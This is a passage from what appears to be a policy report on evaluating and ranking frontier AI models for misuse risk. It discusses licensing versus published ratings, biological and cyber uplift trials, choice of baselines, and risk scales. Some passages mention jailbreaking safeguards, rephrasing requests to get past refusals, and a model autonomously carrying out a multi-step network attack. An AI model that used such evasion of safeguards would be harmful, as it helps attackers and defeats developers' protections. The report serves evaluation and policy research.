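Lyons would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits instead of government approval. Anthropic discovered Mythos's hacking ability through its own tests, held back the public release and gave a small group of companies access so they could strengthen their defences. Lawsuits over actual harm would show which abilities and design choices cause injury, and industry standards could develop from the results.

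Hatheway, discussing the same decision, objects to depending on "which CEO is in charge". Lawsuits also come after the harm. Relying on them may work for ordinary fraud or data theft, where courts can compare many cases and companies can pay damages, but it works badly for an epidemic, which might cost more than any developer could pay. Even for smaller harms, a court would need to know what the developer's tests had found before release, so it would benefit from the records a central body would collect.

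Lyons's other concern is that large companies can absorb the cost more easily than start-ups. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* records that a commenter made the same point to the Commerce Department years earlier, warning that mandatory certification would build a "regulatory moat" around established firms. ARI's spending threshold would exempt most start-ups, and a public body that ran and paid for its own tests would spare them most of the expense. Small companies would still face some pressure to get a rating, because customers might avoid their models without one.

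### When a review becomes permission to publish

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, worries more about political power than about measurement. Writing for the James Madison Institute, he cites China as a warning. Beijing's filing system for AI services grew out of a 2022 rule requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. According to Loesel, regulators first intended a light requirement that applied after release. Over time they began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics, which turned registration into a licence.

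He thinks the same could happen in the United States because a company earns nothing from a model it can't release. An official who controls the release could first ask for protection against cyberattacks, which most people would support. A later administration could ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

This is a strong argument against giving one office the power to hold back a model. It is weaker against a body that only publishes ratings, since a company can still sell a badly rated model. Officials could still use ratings for political ends if they chose what to measure, so a law would need to limit the scale to named dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The law would also have to bar other agencies from treating a poor score as an automatic ban.

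The government has intervened in release decisions even without a formal rater. It issued the order against Fable without a published standard, and ARI says that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Clear legal limits might constrain officials more than having no system. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of severe harm.

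Some opponents of regulation also dislike secret evaluation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders can't verify the White House framework through independent research. A body that published its methods would address that complaint, though probably not Cato's wider objections to regulation.

### The effect on open-weight models

A danger ranking could put open-weight models at a particular disadvantage. Suppose two companies make models with the same abilities as Model A, but only one lets people download the parameters. The ranking would list the closed model with an uplift of 6 in 100 and the open one with 30 in 100, because only the closed model's safeguards would count.

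An open model's higher risk score accurately describes what a determined user can get from it. But the score leaves out the benefits of open release, such as letting researchers inspect the model and hospitals run it without sending patient data to another company. A customer or lawmaker who saw only the ranking might conclude that open release is irresponsible.

Unequal access to models could also bias the ranking. Anyone can test an open model without asking its developer, but the developer of a closed model can refuse to provide the version without safeguards. In a voluntary system, public evidence of danger would therefore come disproportionately from open models.

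The body's best response is probably to publish each model's score with safeguards off beside its score with them on, so that readers can see that the two models have equal ability. It could also report how much a new open model adds to the open models people can already download. Using only that baseline would bring back the problem of many small increases adding up, so the body should keep the internet comparison too. It should also warn readers that the closed model's score of 6 will rise whenever someone breaks the safeguards.

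These changes would make the ranking fairer to open models but wouldn't necessarily improve their position. If a model gives novices much more help with a virus and its developer can't withdraw it, that is a reason for concern whatever its other benefits.

### A voluntary testing period

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, proposes something between compulsory review and no review. A developer would give CAISI a model with significant new abilities two or three weeks before its general release. If tests showed a serious cyber threat, CAISI would immediately tell CISA, which could help potential targets prepare.

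Ball and Frazier made the system voluntary partly because they doubt that the president has the power to make it mandatory. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting order, lets the government prioritise defence contracts, support the production of critical goods and gather information from industry. They think none of these powers clearly allows the government to force a company to hand over a model for inspection. Congress could settle the matter with a new law.

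Supporters of the proposal expect companies to agree to government testing because the alternatives are worse. A developer that released a powerful hacking model days before an election without such testing could be accused of helping someone interfere with the vote. Cooperation might also keep Congress from making review compulsory. Loesel endorses the proposal for similar reasons, while Hatheway argues that CAISI's voluntary agreements already leave it open to industry influence.

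The plan's link between testing and defence is useful but legally uncertain. CISA could use a special recovery fund to help with network protection and similar work only if its director found that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably count as significant. But it is less obvious that a model that makes thousands of future attacks easier amounts to one specific, imminent incident.

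Executive Order 14409 adopted the voluntary approach four weeks later. Ball and Frazier wanted a civilian office to use publicly disclosed tests, but the order put the NSA in charge of a classified threshold.

Two or three weeks of testing may be enough to learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability. Ball and Frazier cite UK AISI's finding that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people about 20 hours. A laboratory trial with hundreds of novices would take much longer. Developers would have to start such a trial well before the testing period began, or release the model without knowing the result.

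## Whether danger beyond internet access can be measured

Researchers can measure uplift by giving some people a model, leaving others with the internet alone, and comparing how well they do. Several research teams have tried this, mostly in biology, and got very different results. Much of the difference comes from the tasks they chose. The internet-only baseline also matters, because the internet now contains a good deal of AI.

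### How an uplift trial works

The most reliable design is the randomised controlled trial, which medical researchers use to test drugs. For uplift, it has five steps:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, such as novices with no laboratory training, and announce in advance what will count as success.
2. They assign each person to a group at random. If people could choose, the ablest might mostly pick the model and make it look more useful than it is.
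3. Both groups get the same task, the same time and the same internet access, but only one group also gets the model. The task is a harmless stand-in that requires similar skills to the dangerous one.
4. Graders who don't know which group a piece of work came from decide whether it succeeded.
5. The researchers compare the two success rates and work out how much of the gap could be due to chance.

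Call the success rate with the model *p*₁ and the rate with the internet alone *p*₀. There are two common ways to express uplift:

Difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Ratio = *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀

With groups of *n*₁ and *n*₀ people, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately:

1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ ]

The imaginary Model A without countermeasures had 40 successes in 100, against 10 in the internet group. The difference of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11, so the true difference probably lies between 19 and 41. The ratio of 4 could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 7.5, because it depends on only ten successes in the internet group. If that group had just one success, a second would halve the ratio but lower the difference by only one percentage point.

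The harmless stand-in can also distort the result. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that less public information is generally available about laboratory work with a dangerous, controlled bacterium than with a common one. Novices who only have the internet may therefore do better on the stand-in than on the real task, which would make the model's uplift look too small. But models also learn from public text, so the model might be less help with the real task. It's hard to know which effect is larger without using the dangerous organism.

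### Planning an attack on paper

The first well-known experiment of this kind is now mostly of historical interest. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise run for the think tank RAND in which teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Judges scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale.

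Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with the other model scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model made no difference, so chance could easily explain both results. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

The exercise could also have missed a real effect. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the researchers as wanting to make the tests more sensitive by using more models and more people. According to the certification company AI CERTs, a team that focused on jailbreaks got the highest score. That team may have shown what skilled users could get from a model, or it may have been lucky.

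Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several later planning trials with stronger models. Participants had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. Participants who used Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

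These trials used stronger models than RAND's, but they still tested only plans. An expert may approve a plan that its author could never carry out. Anthropic acknowledges this, and in 2024 it ran a small pilot in a real laboratory. Anthropic found no uplift among the eight participants, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks, which left the model little room to help.

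### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. This appears to be the summer 2025 trial that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports. In that trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers.

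The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main ones were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use, and the list of supplies included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Hong and colleagues took unusual care to prevent bias. They registered their main measure of success before the trial began, and an independent statistician assigned the groups. Two couriers, who had no part in grading, collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the graders couldn't tell who had used a model. The participants did know, because a chatbot has no convincing placebo.

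Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three main tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, but the true effect of having a model could be anywhere from about 9 points worse to 6 points better. That range is rough because so few people succeeded.

In the earlier estimate of epidemic deaths, Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had assumed an increase of 10 percentage points. The trial showed no sign of an effect that large from mid-2025 models, though its participants and tasks differed from those in the estimate.

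The trial was too small to rule out a serious effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group for an 80% chance.

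Results for the individual tasks and steps suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. In a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, access to AI multiplied success at a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

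Records of participants' activity help explain why the effect was modest. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to handle a sample. Many participants also used the models badly or hardly at all, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. A determined attacker could practise for much longer than the four hours of training participants received, so the trial may understate what a skilled user could do.

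The trial's independence is also open to question, because the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration would have made it hard to hide a bad result. Still, a public body that paid for such trials wouldn't need permission to publish from anyone connected to the companies it was testing.

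### Much the same models at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with much the same generation of models. Participants worked at a computer, answering difficult biology questions or writing code, and spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

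Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds, which are successes divided by failures. The ratio of success rates is about 3.4, and the difference between them is about 12 percentage points. A body that collected uplift results would have to require one measure, or readers might wrongly think a model with an odds ratio of 4.16 was more helpful than one with a ratio of success rates of 3.5.

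The study is weaker than the laboratory trial in some respects. Ten of its 57 participants alternated between working with and without models. On two sets of virology and pathogen questions, novices with models did better than experts with only the internet, but the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often beat the novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49% and the novices with models scored 25%. The novices evidently did not get all they could from the models, so this study too may understate what a skilled user could do.

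The two studies suggest that models in 2025 helped novices find and reason about biological information far more than they helped them use it in a laboratory. A central body that accepted either kind of test as a measure of "biological uplift" could therefore get very different figures for the same model.

| Study | Main models | Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models | Attack plans, nine-point scale | Comparison group | +0.12 and −0.56 points |
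| Anthropic, planning trials | Claude 4 models, without safeguards | Plans to acquire a weapon | Comparison group | Much higher scores |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | A version of Claude | Basic laboratory work | Did well | No uplift seen |
| Hong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, later GPT-5 | Three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | Biology problems at a computer | About 5% | Over 17% |

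All these models are now out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. Developers have since produced models such as GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5, so 5.2% is not a sound estimate for a current model. Hong and colleagues mention one reason to expect improvement, which is that Biomni Lab, a newer system for biologists, makes significantly fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences. The models their participants used often failed at this kind of work.

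Laboratory trials are slow, so the body could run one occasionally and use quicker computer tests in between. It would first need to learn how well the computer tests predict laboratory results, and could start by running both on the same models.

### Hacking

Cyberattacks are easier to test because the dangerous task takes place on a computer. Researchers can build a copy of a company's network and see who breaks in, so they don't have to guess whether success on a screen would carry over to a laboratory. But the copy must be realistic and include defenders who might notice the intrusion.

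Some studies show how hard it is to find a fair comparison. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice, who used an AI hacking tool on five challenges from a past contest, with 29 people who had entered that contest. The novice took part in the study for almost a year and worked under different conditions from the contestants. A good result could be due to the tool, the extra preparation or unusual talent.

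*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses a stronger design called a crossover, in which each person does some tasks with a model and some without. Participants have 30 minutes to repair a flawed program, and they may search the web in both conditions. Hidden tests check whether a repair really works or only appears to. Because each person serves as their own comparison, differences in talent largely cancel out and the study needs fewer participants. The order of the tasks has to vary, since participants learn as they go.

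This study measures how much a model helps defenders, since repairing flaws is defensive work. A government body could use the same design with attacks on a simulated network to measure how much a model helps attackers. Running both versions would be useful because a model that helps defenders as much as attackers may be less worrying than one that mainly helps attackers.

Officials may soon learn little from human trials of the most capable models. If a model can carry out a whole attack itself, as UK AISI's test of Mythos suggests, a novice adds little beyond the instruction to start. The body could then measure the model's own success rate and compare it with that of novices who have only the internet, most of whom would probably fail.

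### What a model replaces and what stops attackers

A trial shows whether people did better with a model, but not whether the improvement matters for a real attack. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn proposes two tests for any claim that a model is dangerous.

The substitution test is whether someone could easily get the same information elsewhere. A chatbot that explains how to make gunpowder adds little danger, because the recipe is in encyclopedias and even novels. The blocker test is whether a lack of information is what stops attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments control the uranium and don't restrict physics textbooks.

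A controlled trial tests substitution directly, because the internet group can use any substitute it finds. For one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the underlying method. The group with models then lost its advantage, averaging 53% against the internet group's 58%. The researchers suspect that models had mainly been helping people find the right source. This result is only suggestive, because some models refused to answer and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

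Internet access can also be only a partial substitute for a model. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that anyone can spend hours learning online how to build a web application, but asking ChatGPT is much easier. Saving time could matter just as much to an attacker who would otherwise give up. Trials should therefore report how long people took as well as how many succeeded. In the laboratory trial, the effect on cell culture was clearer in how long people took than in how many eventually succeeded.

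A cheaper way to test whether a model adds to what people can find online is to ask it questions that internet searches can't answer, which avoids recruiting a new internet-only group for every model. Ackerman and colleagues wrote 1,010 prompts about bacterial weapons that were meant to be impossible to answer with ordinary search tools. Fifteen experts then rated a model's answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and novelty. But search tools may later be able to answer some of these questions, and an expert's high rating doesn't prove that a novice could follow the answer.

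The blocker test is harder because it depends on how the steps of an attack combine. 1a3orn treats difficulty as a sum, so removing a thousandth of it makes almost no difference. But an attacker usually has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply. If 10% of would-be attackers can learn what they need to know, and 1% of those can also get the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid discovery, the overall chance of success is 0.1%. A model that raises the first figure to 40% raises the overall chance to 0.4%.

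In this example, the model quadruples the danger even though knowledge was never the main obstacle. The absolute increase is only 0.3 percentage points, so 1a3orn is right that other obstacles can keep the danger small. But those obstacles don't make the model's contribution negligible, especially if many people try or a single success could start an epidemic.

The laboratory trial removed several of the real obstacles by giving participants equipment, supplies and plenty of time, yet over 90% still failed, with or without a model. This suggests that hands-on skill and the ability to spot a model's mistakes are still serious barriers. But more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which experts had expected novices to find difficult without a teacher.

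The history of attempted attacks offers a little evidence that a lack of information can stop attackers. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, which 1a3orn quotes, suggests that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed partly because its chief scientist didn't understand the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot might well have corrected that mistake, but a textbook might have too, as 1a3orn would say. The paper leaves open how much better models are than search engines.

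Obstacles also change. Anthropic argues that cheaper synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits have made materials less of an obstacle. If so, the same uplift in knowledge will be more dangerous in future, because fewer of the people it helps will fail to get the materials. A ranking by uplift wouldn't show this change, so officials would have to track the other obstacles separately.

### Which internet to compare with

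Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines display above their results, so they did not compare AI with the internet as most people used it in 2025. Zhang and colleagues had their internet group search without Google's AI summaries. Otherwise, both groups would have been using AI. Even in the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, though excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

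"Ordinary internet access" can therefore mean at least three things:

- **No AI:** today's web with AI tools blocked, as in both studies. This baseline shows how much a model adds to what people could do with no AI at all.
- **A fixed date:** whatever people could use at a chosen time, such as the end of 2023, including the models of that time. This shows how much has changed since then.
- **A moving baseline:** everything available on the day of the test, including AI search and open-weight models. This shows how much one new release adds.

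*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as 2023-level technology, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper also reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently state which baseline they use.

A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a developer releases a new model every two years, while search engines improve and other companies release open-weight models. The fixed date is the end of Year 1, when 14 in 100 novices could succeed.

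| Novices who succeed, out of 100 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web with AI blocked | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everything already available | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| With the new model | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Uplift over no AI | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Uplift over the fixed date | Not applicable | 12 | 26 |
| Uplift over everything available | 4 | 8 | 6 |

On the moving baseline, the Year 5 model looks safer than the Year 3 model, although 40 novices now succeed instead of 26. If someone then released an equally capable open-weight model, the next model with the same ability would have an uplift of zero. A ranking based on these figures would rate it least dangerous, even though two in five novices completed the task.

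The moving baseline is still right for some decisions. When officials consider holding back a model, they need to know whether attackers could use another one instead. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a high-level consensus that the risks of releasing open-weight models should be judged against existing alternatives, such as closed models and other technologies. But for officials deciding whether to require checks on DNA orders, the total number of people who could now make something dangerous with any model matters more than how many the latest model added.

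Under California's exemption for public information, the baseline is in effect what people could find without AI, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

A fixed date makes it easier to compare models over time, but researchers can't bring back the internet of 2023. They could reuse the old internet group's results, but volunteers recruited in 2027 might differ from the original ones in education or search skill. Blocking AI tools is more practical because researchers can run a new internet group each time, but it won't recreate a world without AI, since many ordinary web pages now contain AI-written text.

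### When competitors become the baseline

The moving baseline gives developers a way to justify weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 13 organisations and found that at least six referred to competitors' models when assessing risk. OpenAI's policy at the time let it reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

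Meta's policy went further, placing a model at its "critical" threshold only if a particular attack could not happen without that model. Taken literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because an attacker could always use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice.

Google DeepMind's policy also allowed it to consider competitors when deciding whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, marked the policy down for this.

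A developer using such a rule honestly would have to know how capable the competitor's model is, how good that model's safeguards are, and whether weakening its own safeguards would add to the total danger. Williams and colleagues think all three are very difficult to establish. Companies often don't disclose their safeguards and may exaggerate what their models can do.

Whether weaker safeguards would add to the total danger depends on the type of harm. An attacker who wants one set of instructions gains little from a second model that offers the same ones. But accidents become more common as more people use risky models, as Williams and colleagues point out with the example of harmful health advice. Even an attacker may get more from two models with slightly different strengths than from either alone.

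The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the approach as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI companies to a careless virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and suggests that other laboratories' carelessness wouldn't make this acceptable. The comparison works against a company that only points to its competitors. But the laboratory would also be unacceptable under a proper calculation of added risk. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of causing a pandemic in a year, and a second raises the total to about 21%. The second laboratory adds nearly as much danger as the first because an accident in one doesn't replace an accident in the other.

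Developers might also take future competitors into account. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do the same. A public body could at least refuse to count models that nobody has released yet.

The simplest solution is to run trials with three groups. One would use the web with AI blocked, one would use everything already available, including existing AI models, and one would have all of that plus the new model. If the body published all three success rates, readers could calculate the new model's uplift over either of the other groups. The body could rank models by their uplift over no AI and show beside each rank how much the model added to what was already available when it came out.

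A single laboratory trial with 300 to 400 people in each group would need around 1,000 volunteers, so the body could probably afford trials only for the most worrying models. Computer-based tests would be much cheaper.

One trial may not be enough for an open-weight model either, because users can train it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. For a danger ranking, those triggers should include changes outside the model, such as a new tool that helps novices with laboratory steps they now fail.

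## Whether models can be placed on one risk scale

A controlled trial can show how much one model helps people with one task. To rank models, officials need to be able to compare the results of many such trials. This is feasible for a single task, although affordable trials will only distinguish models whose effects differ greatly. Ranking models across several dangers also requires a judgement about how much harm each danger could do, which no experiment can provide.

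A usable scale needs:

- the same tasks for every model, at the same difficulty
- comparable elicitation, so that no model looks safe because its testers tried less hard
- a stated unit, so that readers know what a gap of ten points means
- a rule for combining domains such as biology and hacking

The body should commit to a rule for combining red-team results before it sees any of them. Otherwise officials could pick whichever rule made a company they disliked look worst.

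### Four possible units

The simplest unit is a benchmark score, the percentage of questions a model gets right. Scores are cheap and easy to repeat, but a gap between two of them means little until readers know how hard the questions were. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on SecureBio's test of practical virology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which a model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

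Ordered bands, such as low, medium and high, imply less precision than numerical scores. Companies already use capability thresholds, which are similar. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and every policy in METR's original 2024 review used such thresholds. Bands are easy to understand, but ratings for different risks can't be added together. They therefore don't show whether a model rated medium for both biology and hacking is worse than one rated high for biology and low for hacking.

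Measuring the time or money a model saves would at least give every domain the same unit. If a task takes a novice 200 hours with the internet and 50 hours with a model, the model saves 150 hours, whether the task involves a biological virus or a computer network. But most novices may never finish the task, which would leave no completion times to compare for them. An hour saved on a virus could also lead to far more harm than an hour saved on a phishing email.

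The most ambitious unit for a single risk scale is the probability that a model will cause a disaster. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that a government agency or outside organisation run forecasting models with read-only access to every frontier laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. These models would estimate the chance of named disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development.

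Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In one example, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They then estimate the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people and access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

A probability like this is close to what officials most want to know, because it accounts for attackers' intentions, safeguards and every other obstacle. It also lets them compare biology with hacking, as long as both forecasts use the same number of deaths. But it is very hard to check. If ten models each had a true risk of 0.1% a year, the world would see about one such disaster a century, so nobody could tell from events whether 0.1% or 0.3% was the better estimate.

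Abaluck would therefore test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as the benchmark results of unreleased models and security incidents short of a disaster. In Abaluck's analysis, the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but less well than proven human "superforecasters". A forecaster who predicts benchmark results well could still predict epidemics poorly.

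Abaluck also suggests using the largest of a model's risks as its headline figure. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing a biological disaster and a separate 1% chance of causing a cyber disaster. Its headline figure would be 1%, though its chance of causing at least one disaster is about 2%. A model with a 1.2% biological risk and no cyber risk would rank as more dangerous. Adding the risks avoids this, but only if both disasters are equally bad.

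### Three models and two rankings

Even when models are tested on the same task and scored in the same unit, their ranking can depend on whether the safeguards are on. Suppose a body tests three new hypothetical models, A, B and C. Novices with only the internet succeed 20% of the time. Anyone the safeguards block uses the internet instead and succeeds at the same rate.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
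|---|---|---|---|
| Success without safeguards | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Uplift, in percentage points | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Attempts that safeguards stop | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Success with safeguards | 23% | 27.5% | 30% |
| Residual uplift, in percentage points | 3 | 7.5 | 10 |

With Model A's safeguards on, 90% of users succeed at the internet rate and 10% get the model's full help:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%

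The residual uplift is the original uplift multiplied by the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. Without safeguards, Model A has the most dangerous abilities and Model C the least dangerous, but the order reverses when safeguards are on. Officials worried about theft of the models should use the ranking without safeguards, and those worried about what customers can do this month should use the ranking with them.

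The second ranking is also fragile. Model A ranks last only if its safeguards stop more than 75% of attempts. If they stop fewer than two-thirds, its residual uplift exceeds 10 points and it becomes the most dangerous of the three.

The uplifts measured without safeguards are also uncertain. With 75 people in each group, about as many as in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, the 95% margin of error on each is about 14 points. Model A's true uplift is probably between 16 and 44 points, Model B's between 1 and 29, and Model C's between −4 and 24. The trial would show that Model A helps novices, but not that Model C does.

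To tell Model B from Model C, researchers can leave out the internet group and compare 35% with 30% directly. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370

Telling Model A from Model B would take about 170 in each group. But comparing Models B and C directly with their safeguards on, at 27.5% and 30%, would take more than 5,000 in each group.

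A body that published the exact order of 20 models would therefore be making many claims it couldn't support. Sorting models into bands reduces the problem. If "medium" again means 5 to 20 points, Models B and C are both medium with or without safeguards, so nobody has to decide which is worse. Model A is high without safeguards and low with them. Some uncertainty remains, because Model C's margin of error covers all three bands.

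Another option is to keep ability and safeguards separate. Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers in four domains and, as *10 key insights* explains, identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. This method avoids having to weight ability against safeguards, but it often doesn't produce a ranking. Models A, B and C would all be on the frontier, because each more capable model also has better safeguards.

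Concordia AI also calculates a combined Risk Index. Over a year, its highest value rose by 50% for loss of control and 31% for cyber offence. These figures show a trend within each domain, but the index isn't a probability, so a 50% rise doesn't mean that a disaster became 50% more likely.

### A dashboard that grades nine providers

The closest thing to the proposed public ranking is probably the Systemic Risk Index, a dashboard that Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. It gives nine AI providers grades from A+ to F− for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A higher score means a safer provider. The overall score is a plain average of the four, so manipulation counts as much as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons together.

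Emmerson and colleagues took 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. They grade each model on several altered versions of the questions, such as a paraphrase, a change between formal and casual language, and a simulated workplace scenario with invented documents. Answers to the original versions don't count towards the grade, because models may have seen those questions in training.

Readers can choose between the average over all these versions and a worst-case score, which uses only a model's least safe response to each question. Worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower. The order of the 18 models changes only a little, but some near ties disappear:

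| Model | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

An attacker can rephrase a request until something works, so the worst-case score is probably the better guide to misuse. It is also more sensitive to bad test questions. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered questions still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. Some of the worst answers may therefore come from questions that no longer test the original harm.

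A slider lets readers decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. The formula is:

Score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on an index of general intelligence, and *w* is the weight the reader chooses, from 0 to 1. A capable model that usually refuses harmful requests might have *s* = 80 and *c* = 50, and a weaker one that often complies might have *s* = 50 and *c* = 15. They score 80 and 50 when *w* is 0, but about 63 and 65 when *w* is 0.5, which makes the weaker model look safer.

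The slider makes an important assumption visible, but the score still doesn't measure residual uplift. A model that refused every harmful request would have no residual uplift on these tasks, however capable it was, yet with *c* at 50 and *w* at 0.5 the formula would give it only 71 out of 100.

With the weight at 0, the dashboard mostly measures willingness to help. On a separate multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge, where low scores mean models know the material, Anthropic and Mistral both score 8.1 out of 100. Yet Anthropic gets an A− for weapons risk and Mistral gets an F, because Emmerson and colleagues leave out the knowledge test and grade how models respond to harmful requests. The main cyber tests work similarly. One asks models to do criminal jobs without giving them the tools, and records whether they agree.

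The choice of tests strongly affects these grades. The weapons score combines two benchmarks. On the first, Google scores 97.2 and Anthropic 94.4. On the second, which uses requests for more specific technical help, Google scores 24.6 and Anthropic 77.0. If the dashboard had used only the first benchmark, Google would have ranked above Anthropic. The loss-of-control grade depends on a single set of forced-choice questions.

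A provider's grade can also obscure which models it is based on. Anthropic's grade is based on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, not on Mythos or Fable, the models that worried the US government.

In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the score represented, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent. A government ranking would have many more readers, and most would probably spend less time on it.

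### Grading companies instead of models

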